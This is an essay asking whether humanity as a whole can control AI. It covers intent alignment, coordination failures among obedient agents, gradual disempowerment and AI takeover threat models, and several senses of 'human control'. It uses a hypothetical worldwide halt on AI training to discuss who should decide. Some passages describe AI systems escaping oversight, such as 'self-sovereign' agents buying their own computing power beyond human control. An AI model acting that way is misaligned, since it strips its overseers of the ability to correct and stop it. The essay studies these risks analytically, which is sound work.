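# Can humanity be in control of AI? Group agency, collective choice and weaker forms of collective control

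## Why control of each AI system may not add up to control by humanity

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated aim of governments, AI companies and campaign groups. In September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an international appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under humanity's control. By the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The United States and China had not (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition fronted by popular online creators, warns that AI is developing too fast for humanity to stay in control.

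Much technical work on AI safety addresses a narrower question, whether a particular system does what the people running it want. Even if every system were under somebody's control, humanity as a whole would not necessarily control AI. Ten thousand systems could each do what their owner wants and have ten thousand different owners, and nothing guarantees that those owners would make any decisions as a group.

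Proposals for a worldwide halt to training more capable models illustrate the gap between control of each AI system and control by humanity. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested a global pause on building the most powerful systems. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) that the company thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. Team Human wants a global slowdown through international agreements. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, made a narrower request in *Statement* (2026) after that September's United Nations meetings. He called on every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build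 better AI systems. The same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

A simplified test case is a worldwide ban on training any model more capable than the best one that exists when the ban begins, lasting until a later decision lifts it. Some people want such a ban and others do not, and it is far from clear who would have to agree for humanity to be said to have decided.

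### What intent alignment promises

The standard name for obedience of the relevant kind is intent alignment. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He was using the longer name by 2021, when he was interviewed on the podcast AXRP. Because the definition concerns what the system is trying to do, an aligned system can still misjudge what its operator wants, as a devoted human assistant can.

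Intent alignment leaves open who gives an AI system its orders. It could be a person or a body with wants of its own, such as a company or a ministry. An aligned system serves whoever fills that role, even a small clique. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence powerful enough to dominate everyone, and argues that a few people with a monopoly on an aligned version could take control of the rest of humanity if they chose.

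Spreading the systems more evenly would not guarantee control by humanity either. Suppose two AI companies each have a perfectly aligned system advising their directors on whether to halt training. With invented scores, each company gets 3 if both halt, 1 if both keep training, 4 if it trains while its rival halts, and 0 if it halts alone. Whatever its rival does, a company scores one point more by training, so a loyal adviser that cannot bind the rival recommends training. Both companies train and get 1 each, when halting together would have given them 3 each, even though neither system disobeyed or made a mistake. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual way out is an enforceable agreement between the companies.

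### Obedient systems and undirected results

Public institutions can fail in a similar way. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) assume that every AI system is aligned with both its user's intentions and human values, then consider an agency that invites public comments on a proposed regulation. Writing a comment used to take effort, which kept the number of comments within what the staff could read. With AI, one person can send thousands of distinct, plausible comments with almost no effort, and anyone who wants attention has a reason to send more. The agency must then put up barriers that exclude some people, give up on serious engagement, or have AI sort the comments, in which case any bias in the sorting affects who gets a hearing.

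A low-technology precedent came after the 2020 US election, when activists flooded local election offices with records requests, and places such as Maricopa County had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. Similarly, if a government consulted its public about joining a halt, supporters and opponents could each get excellent help from AI systems and together submit so much that the consultation broke down. Agencies may well adapt, but it is still possible for every user to get what they asked for while the public loses a means of being heard.

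Experiments on AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks for a user, have partly measured such losses on a small scale. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one of its four simulated settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, even though they could message one another, while the single agent achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything also fell, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

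Part of this is due to the agents' lack of skill, which better agents might overcome, and managing a computing budget is very different from governing a society. Teams of four and eight beat the single agent's score when an extra agent, with no jobs of its own, was told to direct the others and rank jobs by value. In a simulated clinic, where patients' agents sought urgent appointments, giving every agent the same instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. So separate agents can do well without one agent in charge, at least in this simulation. But the experimenters wrote the instructions and gave them to every agent, and no one is in a position to do the same for the world's AI companies and governments.

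Collective results can also be bad when interests barely conflict. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents built on GPT models chose between roads. When warned in one added sentence that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although an agent that left the crowded road on its own would have cut its trip by 69 minutes. The choices of agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction, but those agents did not get stuck on a single road. The agents served both their own users and the group badly, so the study is weaker evidence about what happens when agents obey their users than about how systems that reason alike can make the same mistakes.

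### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to depend less on them, without any sudden AI takeover. The paper gives two reasons why these systems serve people as well as they do. People influence them explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott firms and buy what they like. People also influence them implicitly, because economies, cultures and states have always needed human labour and thought to run. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence matters more.

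Replacing human labour with AI would weaken both explicit and implicit human control over the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, and the share that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. A shopper can buy coffee because many people find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and the shopper has money mainly because someone pays for the shopper's own work. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose those wages and, unless governments redistribute on a new scale, their spending power. Firms then have less reason to make what people want. Strikes also lose their force, because employers can replace the strikers with AI.

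States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. A government that lives off its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them, and soldiers can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar income, can be more independent of their citizens. Culture has also depended on people, because an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create ideas and spread them without human hosts.

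Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to rescue a failing one shifts the burden from one to the other. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens who lived on those payments would no longer fund the state. The state would gain economic leverage over them and lose a reason to heed them. Countries also face outside pressure, because one that forgoes AI to protect its people's influence may fall behind one that does not. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have to cap its own income to join the halt, and its citizens could no longer press it to do so by withholding work or taxes.

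Kulveit and colleagues claim there is a substantial risk that this drift will end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and plausibly in extinction or something similar. They think this could happen without AI systems plotting, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. In their view, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though intervention is still possible. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, where the tipping points lie, and what it would mean for a large, complex system to serve the interests of individuals. They also doubt that direct democracy would clearly serve citizens better in the long run, because it would expose the state to harmful cultural shifts.

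The evidence is weakest on the most important question, which is what happens when the economy stops relying on people. Figures on wages and spending show only that it relies on them now. Proponents of the argument concede that no one has ever seen these systems without human participation, and even rentier states need human officials and police. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a later critique, points out that gradual scenarios also assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. The argument therefore holds only if efforts to halt that progress fail or come too late.

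If every AI system is intent-aligned, meaning that it does what some person or body wants, influence would also seem to stay with humans, even if it passes from some people to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply in part that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. That is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would keep obeying, but it gives up the assumption that they obey perfectly. Under that assumption, it is more defensible to conclude that most people could lose influence to a few, or to competition that none of them would have chosen. Not every loss of influence counts as disempowerment, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as a permanent lack of realistic means to restore human influence, which excludes dependence and temporary delegation.

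### A capacity that belongs to a group

"Humanity is in control" is a stronger claim than "people have influence". It implies that humanity as a group can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is roughly the capacity that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes. Coffee drinkers influence the coffee trade every day, but no group of them directs it. So people could lose a great deal of influence to AI even if humanity as a whole was never in control of anything.

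An agent forms beliefs and goals and acts on them, as a person does when deciding to catch a train. A group agent is a group that does this collectively and with reasonable consistency, as a company may when it adopts a plan and carries it out. It is doubtful that humanity is a group agent because, as Chin and colleagues observe, it has no defined seat of authority.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the views of individuals into one view of the group. Under majority voting, the most familiar rule, whichever of two options gets more than half the votes wins. The choice of rule can decide the outcome. If three of five governments favour a halt to AI training and two oppose it, majority voting adopts the halt and a unanimity rule blocks it, even though the governments' views are the same in both cases. Even if the halt is adopted, the two governments that voted against it may go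 on training.

Anyone judging whether humanity is, or could be, in control of AI has to answer several questions. The halt makes each one specific.

1. What does control mean here: the power to call a halt, to enforce one, or something looser?
2. Who belongs to the humanity in question, and do people in countries without an AI industry, or people not yet born, have a say in the halt?
3. Is humanity an agent that could adopt a halt as its own policy, or could it become one?
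4. Can people's judgments about the facts, such as whether further training is dangerous and whether a halt would help, form one consistent view?
5. Can their preferences among halting, slowing down and carrying on form one collective will?
6. Would humanity decide well, or might it halt, or refuse to halt, for bad reasons?
7. Could societies actually steer AI once they had decided?
8. Would enforcing a halt everywhere take a single world authority?
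9. If unified control is out of reach, can people at least challenge and correct the decisions that companies and governments make about training?
10. Can they still change course later at a bearable cost, whether by lifting a halt or by starting one late?
11. Do decisions about training change when what the people want changes, and whose wishes count in practice?

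## Settling what the claim of human control means

People who call for human control of AI may mean any of at least six things. Evidence that one holds is often not evidence that another does, and a halt on training could satisfy some but not others.

### Six senses of human control

Operator control, the narrowest sense, means that whoever runs an AI system can direct and stop it. The test is whether the system complies even when an order interferes with its task. Much of the writing on "loss of control" concerns this sense. For example, Chin and colleagues quote a definition that covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI".

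Human presence requires a person to take part in every decision that matters. One can test for it by checking whether a person made or approved a given decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on human presence and want a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack, according to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018).

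Final human power means that some humans, however few, can overrule AI systems on the largest questions. It fails if no human can change the direction of society. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) counts even "the dictatorial whims of a single human" as human influence over civilisation.

Under joint direction, humanity as a whole decides what happens, through a procedure in which people everywhere have a part. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* endorsed this aim in 2023, calling for people everywhere to "democratically decide" the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. The company said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

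Potential control is weaker. Humanity has it if people could act from today in some way that would lead to them jointly setting the course, even if they do not set it now. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that "technological change might make it possible for humanity to choose its future".

Finally, some people care mainly about satisfied wants, meaning that the world turns out roughly as people wish, no matter who or what brings this about. Assadi describes the opposite case, in which "the world develops in a direction that almost no one would have chosen".

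Humanity can have control in some of these senses and lack it in others, as an invented case shows. Three governments own every company that can train a leading AI model. The companies' AI systems obey all orders, including orders to shut down, but carry out millions of tasks a day that no person reviews. The three leaders agree to halt training because each fears that another will pull ahead. They consult nobody, though most people in the world happen to want a halt. Citizens are still free to organise and can vote out at least one of the leaders.

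| Sense | Does it hold? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | Yes | Every system obeys and shuts down on command |
| Human presence | No | No person reviews most of the tasks |
| Final human power | Yes | The three leaders can overrule any system |
| Joint direction | No | Almost nobody has a say in the halt |
| Potential control | Probably | Citizens can still organise and press for a say |
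| Satisfied wants | Yes, on this question | Most people wanted a halt |

If the leaders lifted the halt a year later against the public's wishes, people would no longer get what they wanted, but every other answer would stay the same. If the leaders instead used their obedient AI systems to make their own rule permanent, potential control would disappear while operator control remained perfect. A minister and a protester could disagree about whether humans control AI in this world and both be right, because they could mean different things by "control". Joint direction is the only sense in which humanity as a whole decides anything, so it comes closest to the literal meaning of "humanity is in control".

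### Meaningful human control of a machine

Researchers have studied operator control and human presence most closely, largely because of weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. The campaign group Article 36 proposed that such weapons stay under "meaningful human control", so that humans keep control of decisions about lethal force and moral responsibility for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but policy-makers and engineers had no detailed account of what it required.

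Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer two necessary conditions for human control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. One, which they call tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A weapon must detect any children near a target and hold back, and it must not report children when there are none. The system must also get the right answer for the right reason. In one example, software learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

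The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. This condition can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

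On this account, a human's presence is neither enough for control nor strictly necessary. An operator may be "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", with too little information or time to do anything else. A system can also follow the reasons of a distant commander, a designer or a legislator without anyone approving each step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still agreed with critics that the weapons of 2018 could not be trusted to start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. They also doubted that existing military procedures would be enough, since a commander can follow the rules without really understanding the machine.

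A system can meet both conditions and still serve bad ends. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count, as long as they are human and relevant. In the case of the halt, every company could therefore have its own training runs under meaningful human control while the race between the companies continued. Under the tracing condition, each system has a responsible person, but there may be nobody who understands and answers for the systems' combined effect.

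### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues start with what people want to do, then turn to machines. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody desires. Their definition requires a goal to be plausibly attainable, reliably achieved and "not a foregone conclusion". Nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because it is impossible, or a win in a fair lottery, because no one can bring it about reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise either, because the sun would rise whatever people did.

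The sunrise example shows that people can get what they want without controlling it. Likewise, in the case of the three leaders, most people wanted a halt and got one, but they did not control it, because they would have got it whatever they had wanted.

Under this definition, whether someone is in control depends on who sets the goal and at what level. A farmer can be in control of the harvest and still go hungry because they don't know how to cook. The goal-setter can also be a company or a loose community, such as the mathematicians who published together as Nicolas Bourbaki and set out to rebuild mathematics in a rigorous, abstract way. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Humanity might also keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, provided it meets Chin and colleagues' four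 requirements for control.

"Can humanity be in control of AI?" deliberately leaves the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, which makes its definition flexible but also lets people disagree about hard cases. For example, a halt that stopped 99 of 100 large training runs would be very reliable by the standards of most laws, but it would have failed if the remaining run produced the model that everyone feared.

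Bales instead distinguishes three ways in which AI systems that seized power could disempower people. Domination is illegitimate power to get people to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach who directs players with their consent has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for instance by obtaining food and shelter or forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

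These losses can occur separately. People could live comfortable and sociable lives while AI systems made every major decision, which would be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI to take over remains speculative. His definition of disenfranchisement sets a low bar for human influence. Humanity is not disenfranchised under the three leaders, because humans still make the decisions, even though billions of people have no part in them. Bales recognises that a small group could use AI to disempower everyone else, but he treats this as a separate problem from AI takeover.

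### How people use the phrase

Some evidence suggests that people mean different things by "human control". In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) compared two new Reddit communities. Members of r/openclaw discussed OpenClaw, software with which people run their own AI agents. Members of r/moltbook discussed Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and humans mostly watch. The researchers collected 865 posts and 1,868 comments up to February 6, 2026, about a week after both communities became active, and used software to sort 698 threads into three topics by the words in them. One analyst then matched each topic to a theme.

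Human control and oversight was the theme of 55% of the r/openclaw material and 20% of the r/moltbook material. Task delegation made up 35% in r/openclaw and under 1% in r/moltbook, where 79% fell under reliability and the risk of faulty execution. The two communities scored 0.418 on a scale where 0 means identical mixtures of themes and 1 means entirely separate ones. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that both communities used the term "human control" but defined it differently. In r/openclaw it meant permissions, limits on what an agent could do and ways to undo mistakes. In r/moltbook it had more to do with trust, who was really speaking and whether an agent's words deserved any authority.

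The figures show clearly that the communities talked about different things. They are weaker evidence that members meant different things by "human control", because the analyst, not the members, applied that label to a whole topic. Most of the r/moltbook material is labelled "reliability", which also fits poorly with the conclusion that this community cared mainly about legitimacy and trust. That conclusion depends more on the researchers' reading of the discussions than on the percentages. A week of posts by enthusiasts is also weak evidence about the wider public.

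Official and corporate statements vary at least as much. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mostly concerns operator control. It requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard their output and stop them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it also requires human presence. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Neither rule gives the public a say in which systems companies build.

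A warning about "self-sovereign" agents from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also concerns operator control. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), such agents could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control. The appeal that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched that same month is harder to classify. It asks for humanity's control, which suggests joint direction, but governments could claim to have met it by keeping final power for themselves.

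OpenAI has since combined several senses of human control in one proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote of preserving "humanity's control over its own future". They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

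Monitoring models is a form of operator control. An agreement among companies would leave final power with a few humans, at least at first. But OpenAI also wants society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is joint direction, and it does not describe how society would do so. Constantin points out that it also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, since a limit with no figure and no enforcer binds nobody, but the companies could still agree on both.

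OpenAI wants limits on superintelligence because, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People might get what they want from such a system but be unable to tell whether they had, or to choose differently. OpenAI therefore does not regard people getting what they want as enough for control.

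### Whether humanity has ever controlled its future

Calls to "remain" or "stay" in control assume that humanity is in control now. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that in a fairly strong sense it never has been. Over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that disease would spread. Nobody chose the transition to the modern world either, or even understood it very well. Garfinkel thinks no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

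Assadi, whose research Garfinkel supervised, explains how this could have happened with agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, so farming societies could support more people. As populations grew, farmers and hunter-gatherers came into conflict over land, and the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity.

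A band of foragers could choose whether to plant crops, but not whether other bands did. An AI company that would prefer a halt to AI development but expects its rivals to keep training models is in the same position. But Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across the world and could not have known where farming would lead, whereas governments today can discuss a halt before the technology they fear exists.

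Modern societies also do some things that competition would seem to discourage. For example, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them more competitive. Assadi suspects that this freedom to resist competitive pressure may not last. If economic growth reaches a limit while populations keep growing, people could fall back to subsistence and have few resources for anything that does not help them compete.

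Chin and colleagues argue that people control a system, if imperfectly, when they can observe it and shape its conditions so that the results they want reliably follow. They are replying to a version of a more radical view, that nobody can control a society because outsiders can only disturb a social system and never command it. Their definition also limits how much Garfinkel's argument proves. People set a worldwide goal of eradicating smallpox and achieved it, so humanity may have controlled particular outcomes without ever controlling its long-run future.

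Like the eradication of smallpox, a halt to AI training is a definite goal that governments could write down and check. But no country gained an advantage over its neighbours by keeping smallpox, while a country that continued to train AI during a halt might gain a great deal, as farmers did over foragers. So smallpox is a weak precedent for the hardest part of a halt, which is getting everyone to keep to it.

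Because "losing control of the future" is so unclear, Garfinkel proposes three more precise versions of the worry. The first is that even the most powerful individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. The second is that people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The third is that humanity will miss a rare opportunity to take control by coordinating strongly and then locking some things in. One version can be true without the others. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Garfinkel observes that those people may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives.

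None of the three requires AI systems to disobey. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The plan failed because of politics, not because of how engineers had designed the bomb. He adds that missing the opportunity would be bad only if the generation that took it would have chosen a better future than the one that came about without it.

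The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument about values, which Carlsmith reconstructs in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. On this account, human values have changed enormously, mainly through competition, chance and economic and technological change rather than because people reasoned their way to better ones. The same process would continue without AI, so distant descendants might have values that people today would find alien. Hanson infers that people who fear future AIs much more than future humans are biased towards their own kind. Garfinkel puts less weight on drifting values. He thinks that farming did not arise because people became fonder of slavery or hierarchy, and that such changes in values largely followed from technology and economics.

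Carlsmith grants that Hanson has found a real difficulty but disputes both the facts and the conclusion. The ancient Greeks might be less horrified by modern values than Hanson supposes, if they could reflect on them. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good enough argument might have changed his mind. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that AIs will fit into human jobs to the claim that they will have roughly human values. And if values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to seek more control over it, not less. Carlsmith is uneasy about that conclusion because it means one generation would be shaping the values of later ones.

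### Whether potential control can be lost

One reply to Garfinkel is that humanity has never controlled its future but might learn to, and could permanently lose that opportunity if it handles AI badly. A stronger version is that AI will take control one way or another, so now would be humanity's first and last chance to decide what kind of future it gets.

*On the emergence of history's reins* makes the reply more concrete by describing a possible "Choice Transition", after which deliberate steering would decide which new forces shape the world. This would require sufficiently powerful actors to foresee long-run consequences, care about them and coordinate to act on them. The world falls far short on all three, but the essay argues that the obstacles are matters of degree, because people already have some foresight, concern for the distant future and ability to cooperate. AI could improve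 forecasting and make agreements easier to negotiate. It could also intensify competition until deliberate steering became impossible, or AI systems could end up doing the steering themselves.

This shows that the idea of losing control makes sense even if Garfinkel is right about the past, but not how much there is to lose. We may have only a small chance of joint direction to lose, and nobody can reliably estimate that chance because no society has made such a transition. Some large projects, such as the founding of the United Nations, partly succeeded, but the essay notes that all of its examples had important consequences that nobody expected.

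The reply also has to specify whose potential is at stake. Assadi would credit humanity with the choice even if only "some group of humans" had set the goals of highly capable AI systems. By the tests above, that would count as final human power even if the group were a dozen people. *On the emergence of history's reins* allows for many choosers, including an informed democracy, but also says that concentrated power could make coordination easier. The easiest way for humans to choose their future might therefore permanently exclude most of them from the choice.

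## Deciding who belongs to the "humanity" that should be in control

If humanity as a whole is to decide what happens with AI, someone has to settle who counts as part of it. Political theorists call the people entitled to take part in a collective decision the demos. Frederick Whelan, who wrote about the problem of choosing them in 1983, named it the boundary problem. Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected it.

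The choice of demos, the group entitled to vote, could decide whether a worldwide halt to AI training goes ahead. Most leading AI companies are in the United States, which has about 340 million people, or China, which has about 1.4 billion. Together the two countries have roughly 21% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Suppose 40% of people in those countries and 70% of people elsewhere favour a halt (invented figures). The halt would fail by 60% to 40% if only the two countries voted, but pass with about 64% if everyone alive did.

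### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that the obvious democratic remedy, a vote on who should vote, leads to an infinite regress. In the case of the halt, the regress would go as follows, assuming that people back whichever electorate would give them the result they want.

1. Governments plan a referendum on the halt but disagree about whether to hold it in two countries or everywhere.
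2. They agree to hold an earlier referendum on that question, which needs an electorate of its own.
3. If only the two countries take part, 60% vote to keep everyone else out. If the whole world takes part, 64% vote to let everyone in.
4. A third referendum, on who may vote in the second, would split in the same way, and so would a fourth.

Each electorate would confirm itself as the right one, so further votes never settle who should vote. The same problem arises in disputes over territory. Arrhenius gives the example of Northern Ireland, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still disagree about who should vote in a referendum. The unionist might want to hold it in Northern Ireland alone or across the United Kingdom, and the nationalist would reject both electorates as a kind of gerrymandering.

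Whelan concluded that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes over who belongs to the people. The economist Joseph Schumpeter was content to let every society define its own people. Dahl found this absurd, because by that standard Britain was arguably a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan conflates two ideas of democracy in reaching his conclusion. One is democracy as a method of making decisions, such as majority voting. People adopt a method to serve some further ideal, and that ideal can also help them decide who should use it. A utilitarian, for example, would give votes to whichever group's voting produced the most well-being. The other is democracy as an ideal in its own right, about the fair distribution of power, which can have implications for who deserves a share. Song (2012),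 in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, also looks for an answer in the values behind democratic procedures, above all equality.

These replies stop the regress, but they rely on an argument about fairness, so people who disagree about fairness will still disagree about the electorate. Three principles have attracted the most support.

### Everyone whom the decision affects

Under the all-affected principle, people whom a decision affects in a relevant way should have influence over it, perhaps in proportion to how much it affects them. For Arrhenius, a decision affects someone if its possible outcomes would leave them better or worse off on some agreed measure. Icelanders have no claim to a say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they may have a claim to a say in the use of hairspray there if it destroys the ozone layer.

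The simplest version of the all-affected principle gives a say to everyone a decision actually affects. The political theorist Robert Goodin found this circular, because who is affected depends on the decision, which in turn depends on who takes part. For example, halting AI development might affect patients who would otherwise have received a drug that AI discovered, while continuing it might affect people who lose their jobs or their lives to a more capable model. In 2007 Goodin therefore proposed counting everyone who might possibly be affected by any outcome of any question that might come up. Song notes that this would entitle virtually everyone in the world to vote on everything.

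*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but argues that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, tries to make the principle usable by counting only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. This would greatly shrink the electorate for most laws but change little for the halt, because the American government has authority over companies on its territory and the effects of their most capable models would foreseeably reach every country.

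Miller (2020) raises a different objection in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubting that a stake in a decision gives anyone the right to help make it. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment and can demand fair consideration, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. By the same reasoning, the fortunes that AI companies' shareholders could lose in a halt are a reason to hear them, but not to let them help decide whether to halt.

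The comparison works less well for people in other countries. Candidates can expect a committee to be impartial between them, but an elected government has strong reasons to favour its own voters. Arrhenius imagines a referendum in which most Americans vote to test a nuclear weapon near the border, where the fallout would harm only Mexicans, rather than in Nevada, where it would harm Americans. Miller replies that other principles can also explain what is wrong here. But fair consideration is hard to secure for people who cannot vote or appeal to anyone obliged to hear them.

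The principle is also hard to reconcile with equal votes. Song observes that if influence should match what people have at stake, Latin Americans might deserve more say than US citizens over some US trade decisions. Someone would have to measure people's stakes in a halt, and the seriously ill, who might want new medicines quickly, could claim more say than the healthy.

### Everyone whom the decision coerces

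The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Arash Abizadeh, one of its best-known defenders, grounds it in personal autonomy. He argues that coercion makes one person an instrument of another's will, so a state that coerces people owes them a part in the process that authorises the coercion. In 2008 he applied this to immigration and concluded that a state must justify its border controls to foreigners as well as to citizens. He considers the demos, the group entitled to a say, "inherently unbounded".

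Some theorists had hoped that this principle would keep electorates close to their present size. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that it cannot, because states already make laws that bind foreigners abroad. Many states, for example, claim the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency or plans terrorism, wherever it happens. Arrhenius goes further, arguing that Swedish law requires him to wear a seat belt even if he never travels by car, since he would be liable to prosecution if he travelled in one without a belt. In the same sense, he argues, South African law binds everyone on Earth, because anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution.

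Miller rejects this reading because few people outside the United States know which American laws they might break, and such laws don't shape their lives. He holds that subjection gives a person a claim to take part only when it opens up some of their real options and shuts off others. If a state extends its laws too far abroad, Miller thinks it should withdraw them rather than give the whole world a vote. Abizadeh's defenders can answer that the threat of coercion matters even when nobody carries it out, since a would-be migrant may stay at home because of the border guards.

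The two readings give very different electorates for the halt. A worldwide ban would legally bind all 8.3 billion people. But almost none of them could train a leading AI model anyway, so on Miller's reading the ban by itself would mainly subject the companies and engineers who could. A halt coerces developers, whereas a decision to let training continue coerces nobody directly, however dangerous the resulting models might be. The principle therefore gives people more claim to a say in restraining AI companies than in leaving them alone. That makes it a poor guide to this decision, because many people mainly fear what will happen without a ban.

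### Existing states as the right units

Song defends the familiar answer that each state's members should form its demos. Democracy requires political equality, which means equal rights and a real opportunity to use them. States have the courts, police and public services to secure both. They also give people a stable group in which to build trust, and representatives know in advance whose interests they must answer for. If every decision needed a new electorate, people might spend more time arguing over who could vote than over the question itself.

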